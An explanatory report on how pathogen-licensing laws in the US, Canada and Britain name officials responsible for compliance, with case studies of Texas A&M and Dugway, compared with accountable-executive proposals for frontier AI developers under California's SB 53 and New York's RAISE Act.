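# Named responsible officials in pathogen licensing and proposed accountable executives for frontier AI

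## What it means to make a named person responsible

A named-individual duty is a legal rule requiring an organisation to identify a particular person who answers for its compliance. Laws on dangerous pathogens give some of the clearest examples. In the United States, a laboratory that holds a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on a federal list) must designate a Responsible Official to act on its behalf and ensure that it follows the rules. In Canada, an applicant must designate a biological safety officer before the government can issue a licence. British banks and American listed companies have similar duties, and legislators have recently tried applying the idea to companies that build the most capable AI systems. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, required those companies to designate senior compliance personnel in a published safety protocol. An amendment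 in March 2026 replaced the protocol with a different document, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

A job title is a poor guide to what its holder can do. Two people may both be "responsible for safety" when one has the authority to close a building and the other can only raise concerns.

### Pathogen licences and frontier developers

A pathogen licence is a government's permission to work with organisms or toxins that cause disease. Under a 2009 Canadian act, nobody may knowingly possess, produce, store, transfer, import, release or dispose of a human pathogen or toxin unless a minister has issued a licence for that activity. One *Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2025), which runs to 2030 and covers the lowest of the act's three risk groups, names its holder and authorises the work subject to annexed conditions. The American equivalent is registration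 with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. According to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the program can halt a single activity, suspend the whole registration so that the laboratory may only keep its stocks locked up, or revoke the registration.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. US state laws define these companies by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of frontier developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains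 that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses training compute to define them. In California, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the company violates its framework, the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

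SB 53 does not require developers to get a licence before training a model. By contrast, a regulator that licenses pathogen work can require a suitable person to be in post before the work starts, and can stop the work if that person leaves and is not replaced. A state that issues no licence needs another occasion to check who is in charge, and another penalty if nobody is.

### Four roles that people confuse

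Talk of "the responsible person" tends to run together four jobs.

The licence holder is the person or organisation that receives the licence from the government and is bound by its conditions. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Roles and responsibilities of individuals associated with a Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2026), the official guide to the Canadian system, says that the licence holder, generally an organisation, "assumes legal responsibility" for compliance. The compliance officer trains staff, monitors compliance by inspecting rooms and reading records, and reports problems. The executive decides the budget, whom to hire and whether a piece of work goes ahead. The contact person keeps the forms up to date and answers the regulator's letters. Canada has a separate post for this, the licence holder representative, whom the agency describes as "the administrative point of contact".

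The Canadian guide has headings for the licence holder and its representative, the safety officer, an optional alternate contact and the people who handle the pathogens, but none for the executive who controls the money. That executive may be the representative, but need not be.

The jobs involved in running a licensed laboratory can be divided among several people, or one person can hold them all. Suppose a microbiologist in Ontario opens a one-room testing business called Kettle Creek. She applies for the licence in her own name and designates herself as the biological safety officer, which the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) allows. She also pays for repairs and opens the post. When the airflow in a safety cabinet fails, she notices, stops work and rings an engineer. Because she holds all four roles, she doesn't have to pass the information to anyone else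 in the business.

Ten years later Kettle Creek has ninety staff. The company now holds the licence, a safety officer does the inspections, an administrator serves as representative, and an operations director controls the budget. The cabinet fails again. The safety officer finds the fault and warns the scientist using the cabinet, who carries on. The officer then reports the matter to the administrator in writing, as the Canadian regulations require when somebody knows of a breach and does not correct it. The administrator forwards the report to the operations director, who has a contract due on Friday and decides that the cabinet can wait. If a technician falls ill, the company has broken its licence conditions, but the safety officer and the administrator have each done their jobs. The operations director, the only person who could have stopped the work, is not named on any form.

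Under the Canadian act, designating the officer does not change the obligations of the licence holder or anyone else. Whether the operations director herself could be penalised is a separate question.

### How an individual becomes liable

A regulator or prosecutor needs a legal basis for holding an individual responsible for an organisation's failure. The four main bases differ mostly in what the individual must have known or done.

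The most direct basis for holding a named person responsible is breach of a duty that the law places on that person. Section 66A of Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out a detailed version for finance. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was then responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred, and the manager "did not take such steps" as a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it. The fault is a kind of carelessness, measured against what the job requires. Ignorance is no defence if a reasonable person in the post would have found out. If a rule like this covered the operations director at Kettle Creek, she would have to explain why it was reasonable to leave the cabinet until after Friday.

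Liability for a false signed statement is narrower. The chief executives and chief financial officers of American listed companies must certify their companies' periodic financial reports. Under section 1350 of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. An officer who signs without knowing that the report falls short does not commit the offence. A certification also covers only the truth of the specific statement, so an executive could truthfully certify that a company follows its own safety plan even if the plan is weak. This is a real limitation for frontier AI frameworks, because the companies write them themselves.

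The third route is personal participation in the company's offence. Under Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), any director, officer or agent who "directed, authorized, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in" an organisation's offence is also guilty of it, even if nobody prosecutes the organisation. Most of those verbs imply that the individual knew what was happening. British statutes instead make officers liable when the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance or through their neglect. This wording appears in the general workplace safety law, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and in the pathogen security provisions of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, where Parliament extended it to any other employee in charge of the premises or of access to the dangerous substance. The British wording is broader because it includes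 neglect. If the operations director read the memo and let the work continue, she probably acquiesced, and the Canadian wording could cover her, but if she left the memo unread in her inbox, the British wording seems more likely to apply.

A person can also be liable because of the position they hold, without proof that they knew of the violation or took part in it. American lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it for food safety offences in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the doctrine, an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless doing so was "objectively impossible". The law firm WilmerHale objects in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* that this makes the real crime "being in the wrong position at the wrong time".

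Section 66A applies only to a manager who holds approval for a designated senior management function, and section 1350 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify. Both provisions identify the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Liability for personal participation and under the responsible corporate officer doctrine doesn't require this. A prosecutor can pursue a director who acquiesced in an offence even if no form ever named her, and the doctrine in *Park* depends on power over the activity that went wrong. Naming someone is therefore not strictly necessary for punishing them, but it lets everyone, including the person named, know beforehand who the responsible person is.

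### Reasons for naming someone, and the standing worry

Knowing beforehand who is responsible is an answer to diffusion of responsibility, where many people share in a failure and no one is held responsible for it. A British parliamentary commission that examined banking after a run of scandals found a great deal of this. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* says that senior figures "continued to shelter behind an accountability firewall". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2013), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, summarised the commission as finding that individuals claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions when things went wrong. Both excuses are harder for a manager to make if their area of responsibility was written down before the failure.

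Naming one person also has a practical purpose, because a regulator dealing with a leak or a missing vial needs to quickly reach someone who is in charge and can make commitments for the organisation. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* allows a laboratory only one Responsible Official at any time, with an approved alternate to step in, and requires that official to have authority to speak and act for the laboratory.

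The more ambitious reason is deterrence. The Supreme Court argued in *Park* that personal liability gives executives a duty to set up measures that prevent violations, as well as a duty to clean up afterwards. The editors who introduced an article by Adam Samuel, a commentator on financial regulation, wrote that the British legislation was meant to "strike fear into the hearts of top people" who were tempted to cut corners. Such fear helps only if the penalty is likely enough to notice and falls on someone with the power to change things. Fear of a penalty would not have helped the safety officer at Kettle Creek get the cabinet repaired.

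*Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a commentary by the law firm CMS on its Law-Now site, objected to holding individuals criminally liable for decisions that boards usually make together. This objection has some force against criminal penalties but less against a duty to take reasonable steps, because a manager whose colleagues outvoted her can show how she tried to stop them.

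A worry that is harder to resolve is that the named person becomes a scapegoat. Samuel recalled that before 2001, when British financial firms still largely regulated themselves through industry bodies, a firm warned by one of those bodies of more serious enforcement action would have "gently retired off compliance officers" and other senior managers. Individuals did face consequences, but the firm avoided worse by removing them, and a compliance officer may well have been the person who had argued against the conduct.

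Naming a responsible person becomes a formality if that person lacks the authority to act. American regulations require a Responsible Official to have the authority to act on behalf of the entity. Even so, at a training session in July 2023, the regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, polled its audience on the question, "Do you have the authority to act on behalf of the entity?" (*Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Roles and Responsibilities*, 2023). The poll may have been only a warm-up, but the regulator would have had little reason to ask if it had been entirely sure of the answer.

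### Five questions to ask of any design

Most of the difference between a useful appointment and an empty one comes out in the answers to five questions.

1. Does the person have authority, money and the power to stop work? The US regulation, in the text that FindLaw publishes, requires that the Responsible Official have "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity". The Federal Select Agent Program classes a laboratory's failure to provide adequate authority as a serious departure, the same grade as letting an unapproved person reach the pathogens. Money is harder to find in a statute. A fair practical test is whether the person could halt an experiment, or a training run, this afternoon without a signature from whoever loses by the delay.

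2. Does the regulator vet or approve the person? The Responsible Official needs a security check by the FBI and then the regulator's approval, and a British senior manager needs approval before taking up the function. Canada's regulations set qualifications for the safety officer. SB 53 has no equivalent. When a frontier developer releases a model it must publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate" with it, and an email address would seem to do.

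3. Is the duty specific, with a stated standard of fault? The Responsible Official must "ensure compliance", which states a result and leaves open how hard the official must try. The British finance rule ties the manager to one area of the business and to the steps that a reasonable person in the post would take. A manager can plan around that, and a tribunal can apply it.

4. Is there a personal penalty that the employer cannot absorb? Many laws provide only an entity penalty, a fine or licence sanction that falls on the organisation; the civil penalty in SB 53 is one. Even a fine on an individual loses its sting through indemnification, where the company or its insurer pays. The FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* closes this off for the FCA's own fines. A firm may not pay a penalty that the FCA has imposed on an employee or director, and may not insure anyone against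 one. Insurance for the costs of defending the case remains lawful, so the individual pays the fine but not necessarily the lawyers.

5. Can the person report to the regulator without being dismissed for it? Canadian law forbids anyone to obstruct the biological safety officer, but the officer's written report of an uncorrected breach goes to the licence holder, which is usually the employer. American laboratories must give staff the numbers of government hotlines that take anonymous reports. On this point SB 53 is stronger than on the other four. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they take well-founded concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it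 would have dismissed the employee anyway. The protection depends on the work the employee does, and no developer has to give any of these people a named post.

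## The Responsible Official in US select agent law

### From shipping rules to a permanent post

The first federal rules on select agents took effect in April 1997 and applied only to laboratories that sent or received the listed pathogens, so a laboratory could keep anthrax without being covered. After the 2001 anthrax letters to journalists and senators, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended federal control to possession and use. The first rules under the act appeared that December in the Federal Register (2002) and covered universities, drug manufacturers and government laboratories. The health secretary decides which human pathogens to list and, under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, must weigh an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, and whether treatments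 or vaccines exist.

The regulations have three parallel versions, for pathogens of humans, animals and plants. The human version is *Select Agents and Toxins*, part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Section 73.9 sets out the Responsible Official's qualifications and duties. The animal rule (9 CFR 121.9) and the plant rule (*Responsible official*, 7 CFR 331.9) repeat its core requirements almost word for word.

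The 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations listed five requirements for the Responsible Official, the last of which was to ensure annual inspections. Amendments in 2012 and 2017 brought the total to nine by adding physical presence at the laboratory, a duty to give staff government hotline numbers, and two duties about procedures for killing pathogens.

On 30 January 2024, the agriculture department proposed writing several existing policies on Responsible Officials and their alternates into the regulations (Federal Register, 2024). The package also included clearer definitions of theft, loss and release (Federal Select Agent Program, *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*). But the final rules that December changed only the list of agents, removing five (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024). CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of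 Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) left the other proposals to "a separate regulatory action". As of mid-August 2026, section 73.9 had not changed since January 2017. A notice the following month proposed a new form for reporting select agents found unexpectedly, which would add paperwork but not change the Responsible Official's role (*Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*).

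The United States had 230 registered laboratories at the end of 2024, according to the latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program. Universities and colleges made up 36% of them, state and local government bodies 29%, companies 17%, federal agencies 13% and private non-profits 5%. Each has one Responsible Official, and the program bars anyone from holding the post at two laboratories, so about 230 people have the job.

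### Vetting, and who goes through it

A laboratory cannot register until the government has approved its Responsible Official. A scientist who registers in her own name becomes the official automatically. Approval follows a security risk assessment, for which applicants submit a form, photo identification and fingerprint cards. An FBI unit called the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then searches official records for legal bars such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, or unlawful presence in the United States. Everyone with access to select agents goes through the same check. In 2024 the unit found 18 people with such a bar, and none of the four appeals succeeded.

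This screens for people who might misuse a pathogen. It doesn't test whether an applicant can run a safety program, and the regulations don't require a particular degree or length of experience for the post.

The vetting also covers people above the Responsible Official. At a private company or university, anyone who "owns or controls" the organisation must pass the assessment. Under eCFR part 73, this includes anyone in a managerial or executive position over the select agents or the staff with access to them. If Kettle Creek were an Ohio company with select agents, its operations director would probably need FBI clearance and the government would have her name on file, but clearance would not give her any safety duties. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this requirement, so the government may not have on file the name of the vice-president who controls the laboratory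 budget at a state university.

When a laboratory loses its Responsible Official, it must notify the government immediately. It can go on possessing or using select agents only if it appoints another approved person who meets the requirements, so it has good reason to have a cleared deputy ready. A dismissal is also hard to hide, because whenever a laboratory terminates somebody's access to select agents, its Responsible Official must immediately tell the regulator and give the reasons. Presumably this rule covers a dismissed Responsible Official who had access, and the successor would give the reasons.

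Turnover seems fairly high. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 46 registration amendments under the heading "Change Responsible Official", one for every five laboratories. If each amendment replaced one official with another, the average official serves about five years.

### What the official must do

The official must first be familiar with the regulations, and inspectors have found one who was not. That example appears in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials (RO)* (2021), a set of training slides that pairs each requirement with examples of what inspectors have found. In another example, the official had not made sure that the laboratory updated its plans and inventory records.

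The responsible official must also have authority to act for the laboratory. The regulation does not specify what this requires, so the Federal Select Agent Program does so in guidance. Under this guidance, the official should hold a position that staff working with select agents recognise as authoritative, and should have direct input into changes in operations, personnel and facilities. Institutional committees that review the work should help the official without limiting his or her authority. The official should also be able to "either make budget decisions or influence these decisions", so that the laboratory maintains its equipment and physical security and repairs its containment rooms.

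Influencing a budget decision is very different from making one. The safety officer at Kettle Creek arguably influenced the decision about the broken cabinet, since the operations director received the report before choosing to wait. The guidance describes what the official "should" be able to do, and the regulation itself doesn't mention money. Inspectors sometimes object to a lack of authority. In one example from the Federal Select Agent Program slides, the owner or senior leadership had failed to appoint an official with authority to act and speak for the laboratory, and breaches of the regulations followed. The finding places the fault with the leadership, which is sensible because officials cannot grant themselves authority.

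The regulations give the official some specific powers. Before a laboratory changes anything on its registration, such as a room, a pathogen or a line of work, the Responsible Official must apply for an amendment, and the laboratory must wait for approval. A professor who wants to start work on a new virus therefore needs the official to apply. At laboratories with Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties, people may enter outside normal hours only if the official or a designee has specifically approved them. Neither power lets the official stop an experiment that the registration already covers. To do that, the official must rely on the general authority to act for the laboratory, which largely depends on the leadership's willingness to back it.

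The fourth requirement, to ensure compliance with all of part 73, covers nearly everything else. The laboratory must have written plans for biosafety, security and incident response, review them every year, test them with drills and train its staff in them. Inspectors have cited this requirement when laboratories failed to train people, keep an accurate inventory or report releases of select agents.

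The regulation requires the Responsible Official to be present in person, not just by telephone or video. Under the Federal Select Agent Program manual, the official's duty station should be within a reasonable distance of every registered area. At one laboratory, the official and the alternate told inspectors that they were sometimes out of town at the same time, which left neither able to respond promptly to an accident.

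The official must also ensure that every registered space is inspected each year, and that the laboratory corrects any deficiencies found and documents the corrections.

Two further duties concern inactivation, the treatment of a pathogen with heat, chemicals or radiation so that people can handle it safely outside containment. If a treatment fails, laboratory staff may send out live material that they believe is dead. The official must review each inactivation procedure annually, and again after a failure, a change in the procedure or a change of lead scientist. The official must also investigate any failure, and report it to the government immediately if the cause remains unexplained or the material had already moved to another location.

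The Federal Select Agent Program slides also report how often inspectors cited each of these duties between July 2019 and May 2020. Of 39 citations, 20 concerned annual inspections, eight the review of inactivation procedures, six the hotline numbers, three the general duty to ensure compliance, and two other reports. None concerned lack of authority, lack of knowledge or absence from the site.

The figures may mean that laboratories nearly always appoint suitable people and then fall behind on the paperwork, or that inspectors find what is easy to see. An inspector who asks for the file will notice a missing inspection record, but may not discover that an official lacks real authority until the official asks for something expensive. The slides show that inspectors have found officials without authority at some point, so the zero probably understates the problem, though eleven months of figures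 can't show by how much.

### One official, several alternates

A laboratory may designate several alternates, and whichever one is standing in must have the official's full authority and control. But inspectors found one alternate who, while the official was absent, could not open the current safety plans or produce the required records. Unlike the official, an alternate may serve at more than one laboratory if he or she can meet all the requirements at each.

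The official can also delegate writing the risk assessments and plans, training staff and keeping the records. Under the Federal Select Agent Program manual, the official still has overall responsibility for these tasks, must know about everything the laboratory submits to the program, and must keep up with what is happening on site.

The program's annual report sorts laboratories by type but does not sort their Responsible Officials by rank, so the best clue to who holds the post is the duties themselves. A vice-president for research has the budget and standing for the job but is unlikely to check freezers against an inventory, while a biosafety manager will check the freezers but has to ask for the money. The manual seems to be written for a biosafety manager, since a vice-president would hardly need its advice to communicate with "upper management" and gain the support of senior managers.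 A laboratory can make one of them the official and the other the alternate, but a vice-president who is the official remains responsible for a great deal of work that somebody else does.

The Federal Select Agent Program's totals for 2024 give some idea of the responsible official's workload. The average laboratory had about 40 people with approved access and about four registration amendments that needed the program's review. Each of those 40 people needs refresher training every year, and the laboratory must record how it checked that they understood it. The program carried out 196 inspections, nearly one per laboratory. Large institutions will be well above these averages and small ones below. At the training session where it polled officials on their authority, the program also asked which responsibility they found most challenging. It offered four answers, none of them a scientific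 task: annual requirements, drills, physical presence and keeping the registration up to date.

### An exposure, from bench to agency

Under US select agent law, a release includes any escape of a select agent that exposes a worker, even if nothing leaves the room. A needlestick is a standard example, as when a technician at a registered university laboratory pricks her thumb while injecting a mouse with *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia.

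The technician must tell the Responsible Official immediately, because the regulation obliges her laboratory to require such reports from everyone with approved access. The official, or the alternate if the official is away, goes to the laboratory and follows the incident response plan, which must already set out emergency medical treatment and lines of authority. Because *F. tularensis* is a Tier 1 agent, the laboratory must also have enrolled her in an occupational health program before the accident. The program's doctors can monitor her for symptoms or start antibiotics.

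The laboratory must then immediately notify one of the two agencies that run the program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the health department or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) in the agriculture department. The call will normally go to CDC because *F. tularensis* is a human pathogen on the health department's list. The regulation doesn't define "immediately" in hours, but waiting until Monday would be hard to defend. The caller must give the name of the agent, an estimate of the quantity, the time and place, the number of people who may have been exposed, the hazards and what the laboratory has done so far. The legal duty to report falls on the registered "individual or entity", although under the program's manual the official is expected to submit the report.

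By the following Friday, the laboratory must send a full written report on Form 3. The program reviews it to judge how likely an exposure was. Meanwhile, the laboratory must review its three plans in light of the accident and revise them if necessary. It must keep its records of the incident for three years.

Other events have their own time limits under eCFR part 73.

| Event | Who must report it | Time limit |
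|---|---|---|
| A laboratory identifies one of the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax or Ebola virus, in a diagnostic sample | Responsible Official | Immediately, then Form 4 within seven days |
| A laboratory identifies any other select agent in a diagnostic sample | Responsible Official | Form 4 within seven days |
| A laboratory identifies a select agent in a sample sent to test its competence | Responsible Official | Form 4 within 90 days of receiving the sample |
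| Theft or loss | The laboratory | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS and to law enforcement, then Form 3 within seven days |
| Release | The laboratory | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS, then Form 3 within seven days |
| Inactivation fails without explanation, or after the material has moved | Responsible Official | Immediately |

Laboratories miss these limits. One waited ten days to report bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, which belong in the first row of the table.

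The sequence depends on the technician speaking up and the official then passing the information on. Staff who doubt that the official will do so can call the hotlines anonymously, but few people use them. The Federal Select Agent Program annual report records no more than five hotline reports in any year since 2015.

The same annual report shows a larger gap in what the office can do, because most of the releases reported in 2024 came from unregistered laboratories, which have no Responsible Official. They accounted for 190 of the 273 releases, and registered laboratories for the other 83. In the unregistered laboratories, staff typically handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn afterwards what was in it. After releases that year, 945 people received monitoring or treatment, 876 of them at unregistered laboratories, and none fell ill.

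### What can reach the official personally

The health department's Inspector General can impose civil penalties for breaches of the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis for civil money penalties* sets base limits of $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for any other person, which includes a university or company. The Federal Register (2026) for 28 January lists the inflation-adjusted limits as $435,272 and $870,549. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office (OMB) then cancelled the next round of increases because a lapse in government funding had left it without the October 2025 price data.

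The penalty limit for individuals applies to "any person" involved in possessing, using, receiving or transferring select agents in violation of the rules. This can include a scientist who packs a parcel badly as well as the Responsible Official, for whom there is no separate penalty.

It is less clear whether the official is liable for other people's breaches by virtue of holding the post, or only for his or her own acts and omissions. Part 73 does not expressly make the official liable for someone else's breach. On a narrow reading, the official is liable for failing to do what section 73.9 requires, such as ensuring that annual inspections take place. But section 73.9 also requires the official to "ensure compliance" with all the regulations, with no exception for an official who took reasonable steps. On a broad reading, any breach by anyone in the laboratory is therefore also an omission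 by the official, so liability that is formally for the official's own conduct could come close to liability for holding the post.

In at least one case, the Inspector General has instead used the duty to penalize the entity. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* describes a laboratory that sent vials of a select agent to Florida and Virginia. The agent escaped from the vials in transit, and investigators alleged, among other counts against the laboratory, that its Responsible Official had failed to ensure compliance with the packaging rules.

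The criminal offences depend on what a person did and knew. Under section 175b of the federal criminal code, a person with any of the legal bars the FBI checks for faces up to ten years in prison for possessing or shipping a select agent. Knowingly possessing one without the required registration carries up to five years, as does transferring one to someone the sender knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. An official who approved such a transfer with that knowledge could be prosecuted, but the wording would not cover an official who merely failed to notice a colleague's offence. The more realistic danger for an honest but frightened official is the general offence of knowingly making a false statement to the federal government, because the official is responsible for so many of the laboratory's forms. That offence also carries up to five years.

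The government can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration for breaches of the rules, to protect public health, or if the Responsible Official turns out to be subject to a legal bar or is reasonably suspected of terrorism. A laboratory whose registration is suspended must also follow the government's instructions on what to do with its stocks. The government suspended and revoked no registrations in 2024. The nearest equivalent for an individual is losing access approval, which the government can revoke when it considers this necessary to protect public health and safety. The individual has 180 days to appeal. For somebody whose career is in high-containment laboratories, losing approval may be worse than a fine, particularly as part 73, unlike the FCA's rules, does not ban an employer from paying the fine.

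## Who was penalised after US laboratory failures

The US government can fine a Responsible Official, prosecute one for a knowing offence, or withdraw the access approval the job requires. No public case has been found in which it did any of these because an official had failed in the role. When laboratories have broken the select agent rules, the government has penalised the laboratories, even when investigators blamed the official by title.

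### Texas A&M University

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness, during an experiment. Two months later, a clinic told the university that three more of its researchers had tested positive for exposure to the microbe that causes Q fever. Both microbes were then select agents, so the university should have notified the government immediately and sent a full report within seven days, but it did neither.

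The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit in Austin that monitored biodefence research, exposed the cases. It requested the university's records under a Texas public information law that, according to the group's statement on OpEdNews, carries civil and criminal penalties for false replies. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the university told CDC about the *Brucella* infection only in April 2007, after the group's inquiry. That June, the Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that the group had also obtained documents about the Q fever exposures. A private company would not have had to answer such a request, so similar infections at one might have stayed secret.

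A university official defended its handling of the Q fever cases by saying that its occupational health policy had not required it to report mere exposure, and that it reported the cases once the policy changed in April 2007. CDC said that it never received those reports, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. The federal rule made no exception for a laboratory's own policy, and a Responsible Official who knew the regulations should have seen the conflict.

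CDC inspected the laboratories in mid-April and, on 30 June 2007, ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP News's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never issued such a broad order. *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (CIDRAP News, 2007) reports that CDC published a long list of violations in September and said the suspension would last until the university had corrected them.

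That same month the university proposed a fine of $10,000. In February 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million, the largest select agent penalty up to then. In the CIDRAP News article *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, an inspector general's spokesman said there had been more than a dozen violations, which at the legal maximum of $500,000 each would have come to over $6 million. The university disputed the number of violations.

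The inspector general put much of the blame on the Responsible Official. According to the HHS OIG summary, the official was unfamiliar with the regulations and failed to apply for a necessary amendment to the registration, get approval before researchers aerosolised select agents, or ensure that the university corrected problems found in its annual inspections. Other allegations, such as letting researchers handle select agents without clearance, concerned the university as a whole. The university denied liability, which is routine in these settlements.

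The summary gives the official's title but not a name, and it doesn't mention a penalty or whether the official kept the job. Elsa Murano, the president who agreed to the settlement, had arrived after the failures. She had been in office for six weeks, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. She said that the university would pay with "research-compliance dollars", as Occupational Health & Safety reported in *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). That money was set aside for preventing such failures.

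The suspension probably did more than the threat of a fine to produce the settlement. The maximum fine was the same in September, when the university offered $10,000, and in February, when it agreed to pay $1 million. By February its laboratories had been shut for more than seven months, and it had an $18 million federal grant for research on bioterrorism agents. Murano said she hoped the payment would help get the suspension lifted. The change of president may also have mattered. Murano would not explain how the two sides arrived at the figure.

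### Dugway Proving Ground

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax, treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them, and shipped them to other laboratories, which used them to develop detectors and medical tests. In May 2015 a private company found that some of the supposedly dead spores could still grow. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Thirty-one people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

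Dugway had made similar mistakes before. In April 2007 it sent out live anthrax with a certificate stating that the spores were dead, although its own test had shown that some were alive. In 2008 and 2010 it made three unauthorised shipments of botulinum toxin. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the health department's Inspector General, described these cases to Congress in *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2015). After each investigation, his office wrote to Dugway, telling it to examine and correct its practices. The office sent the letter about the anthrax in December 2009, more than two and a half years after the shipment. Federal News Network (2015) remarked that the letters "seem to have had little effect".

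The Inspector General does not fine federal laboratories. Demske said a fine would only move money from an agency's budget to the Treasury, and might leave the laboratory with less to spend on compliance. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to fining an individual, who would lose the money personally. If the Inspector General were ever to fine a Responsible Official, one at a federal laboratory with repeated violations would be an obvious first choice. Instead, his office addresses its letters to "high-ranking officials with oversight responsibility" for the laboratory.

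At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2015, Representative Mullin of Oklahoma asked who was responsible for the procedures behind Dugway's "death certificates", the documents stating that a batch of anthrax was dead. The Defense Department's witness, Christian Hassell, began to say that it would be the scientist, but Mullin cut him off. Neither the CDC witness nor Demske could answer. Federal law required Dugway to have a Responsible Official, one named person who answered for compliance, but nobody mentioned that official in this exchange.

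One explanation is that dead anthrax was exempt from the select agent rules. After certifying a batch as dead, the laboratory no longer treated the shipment as needing the official's attention. The official still had to ensure that live anthrax did not leave without authorisation, but had no specific duty to check the method of killing it. Regulators added that duty in January 2017.

Another member, Representative Bucshon, asked repeatedly who had lost their job. Hassell said the Defense Department had not yet taken action against anyone and a second investigation would look into individual accountability. Major General Paul Ostrowski led this investigation for the Army. He and ten investigators interviewed 69 witnesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

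The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the live shipments, partly because researchers did not know enough about how much radiation the spores could survive or whether damaged spores could repair themselves. When staff retested the 33 batches still in Dugway's stocks with a new CDC method, 17 contained live spores. The investigators could not tell whether that method would have caught the problem at the time.

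They were much harder on the laboratory's management. They found a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, in which leaders failed to investigate accidents and blamed outsiders. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced death certificates. Managers had cut staff, given those who remained extra duties and put too little money into quality control. Outside inspectors had missed all this, partly because they checked written procedures and the state of the building but not how the laboratory produced its anthrax.

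The report recommended that the Army consider holding twelve people accountable. Five were leaders, including two former commanders of the site, four had oversight duties, and three were laboratory technicians. The report's public summary does not identify the Responsible Official as one of them. If the official was among the twelve, they were most likely one of the four with oversight duties, but the Army blacked out every name except Brigadier General William King, who commanded Dugway from 2009 to 2011. The investigators wrote that King "repeatedly deflected blame". The Inspector General's first letter to Dugway probably arrived while he was in command.

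King had become a brigadier general in February 2015, three months before the live shipments came to light. When the Army released its findings in January 2016, he was running its command for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The investigators left any punishment of the twelve to the Army's leadership. Eleven are unnamed, so an outsider cannot easily trace what happened to most of them.

The select agent program did penalise the laboratory. In August 2015, Ostrowski's team found contamination outside the primary containment in one of the laboratory's rooms and told CDC, which inspected again. CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on 28 August and for all other select agents three days later. The contamination was the immediate cause of the suspensions, which came three months after the live shipments were discovered.

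### The inspector general's penalties

Texas A&M and Dugway are unusual cases, but the Inspector General's wider record follows the same pattern. Between 2002 and July 2015, CDC referred 68 cases involving 53 organisations to his office, according to Demske. The office found violations in 30 of them, imposing 20 civil penalties totalling $2,414,000 and sending warning letters in the other ten. It closed 32 cases without action, and six were still open.

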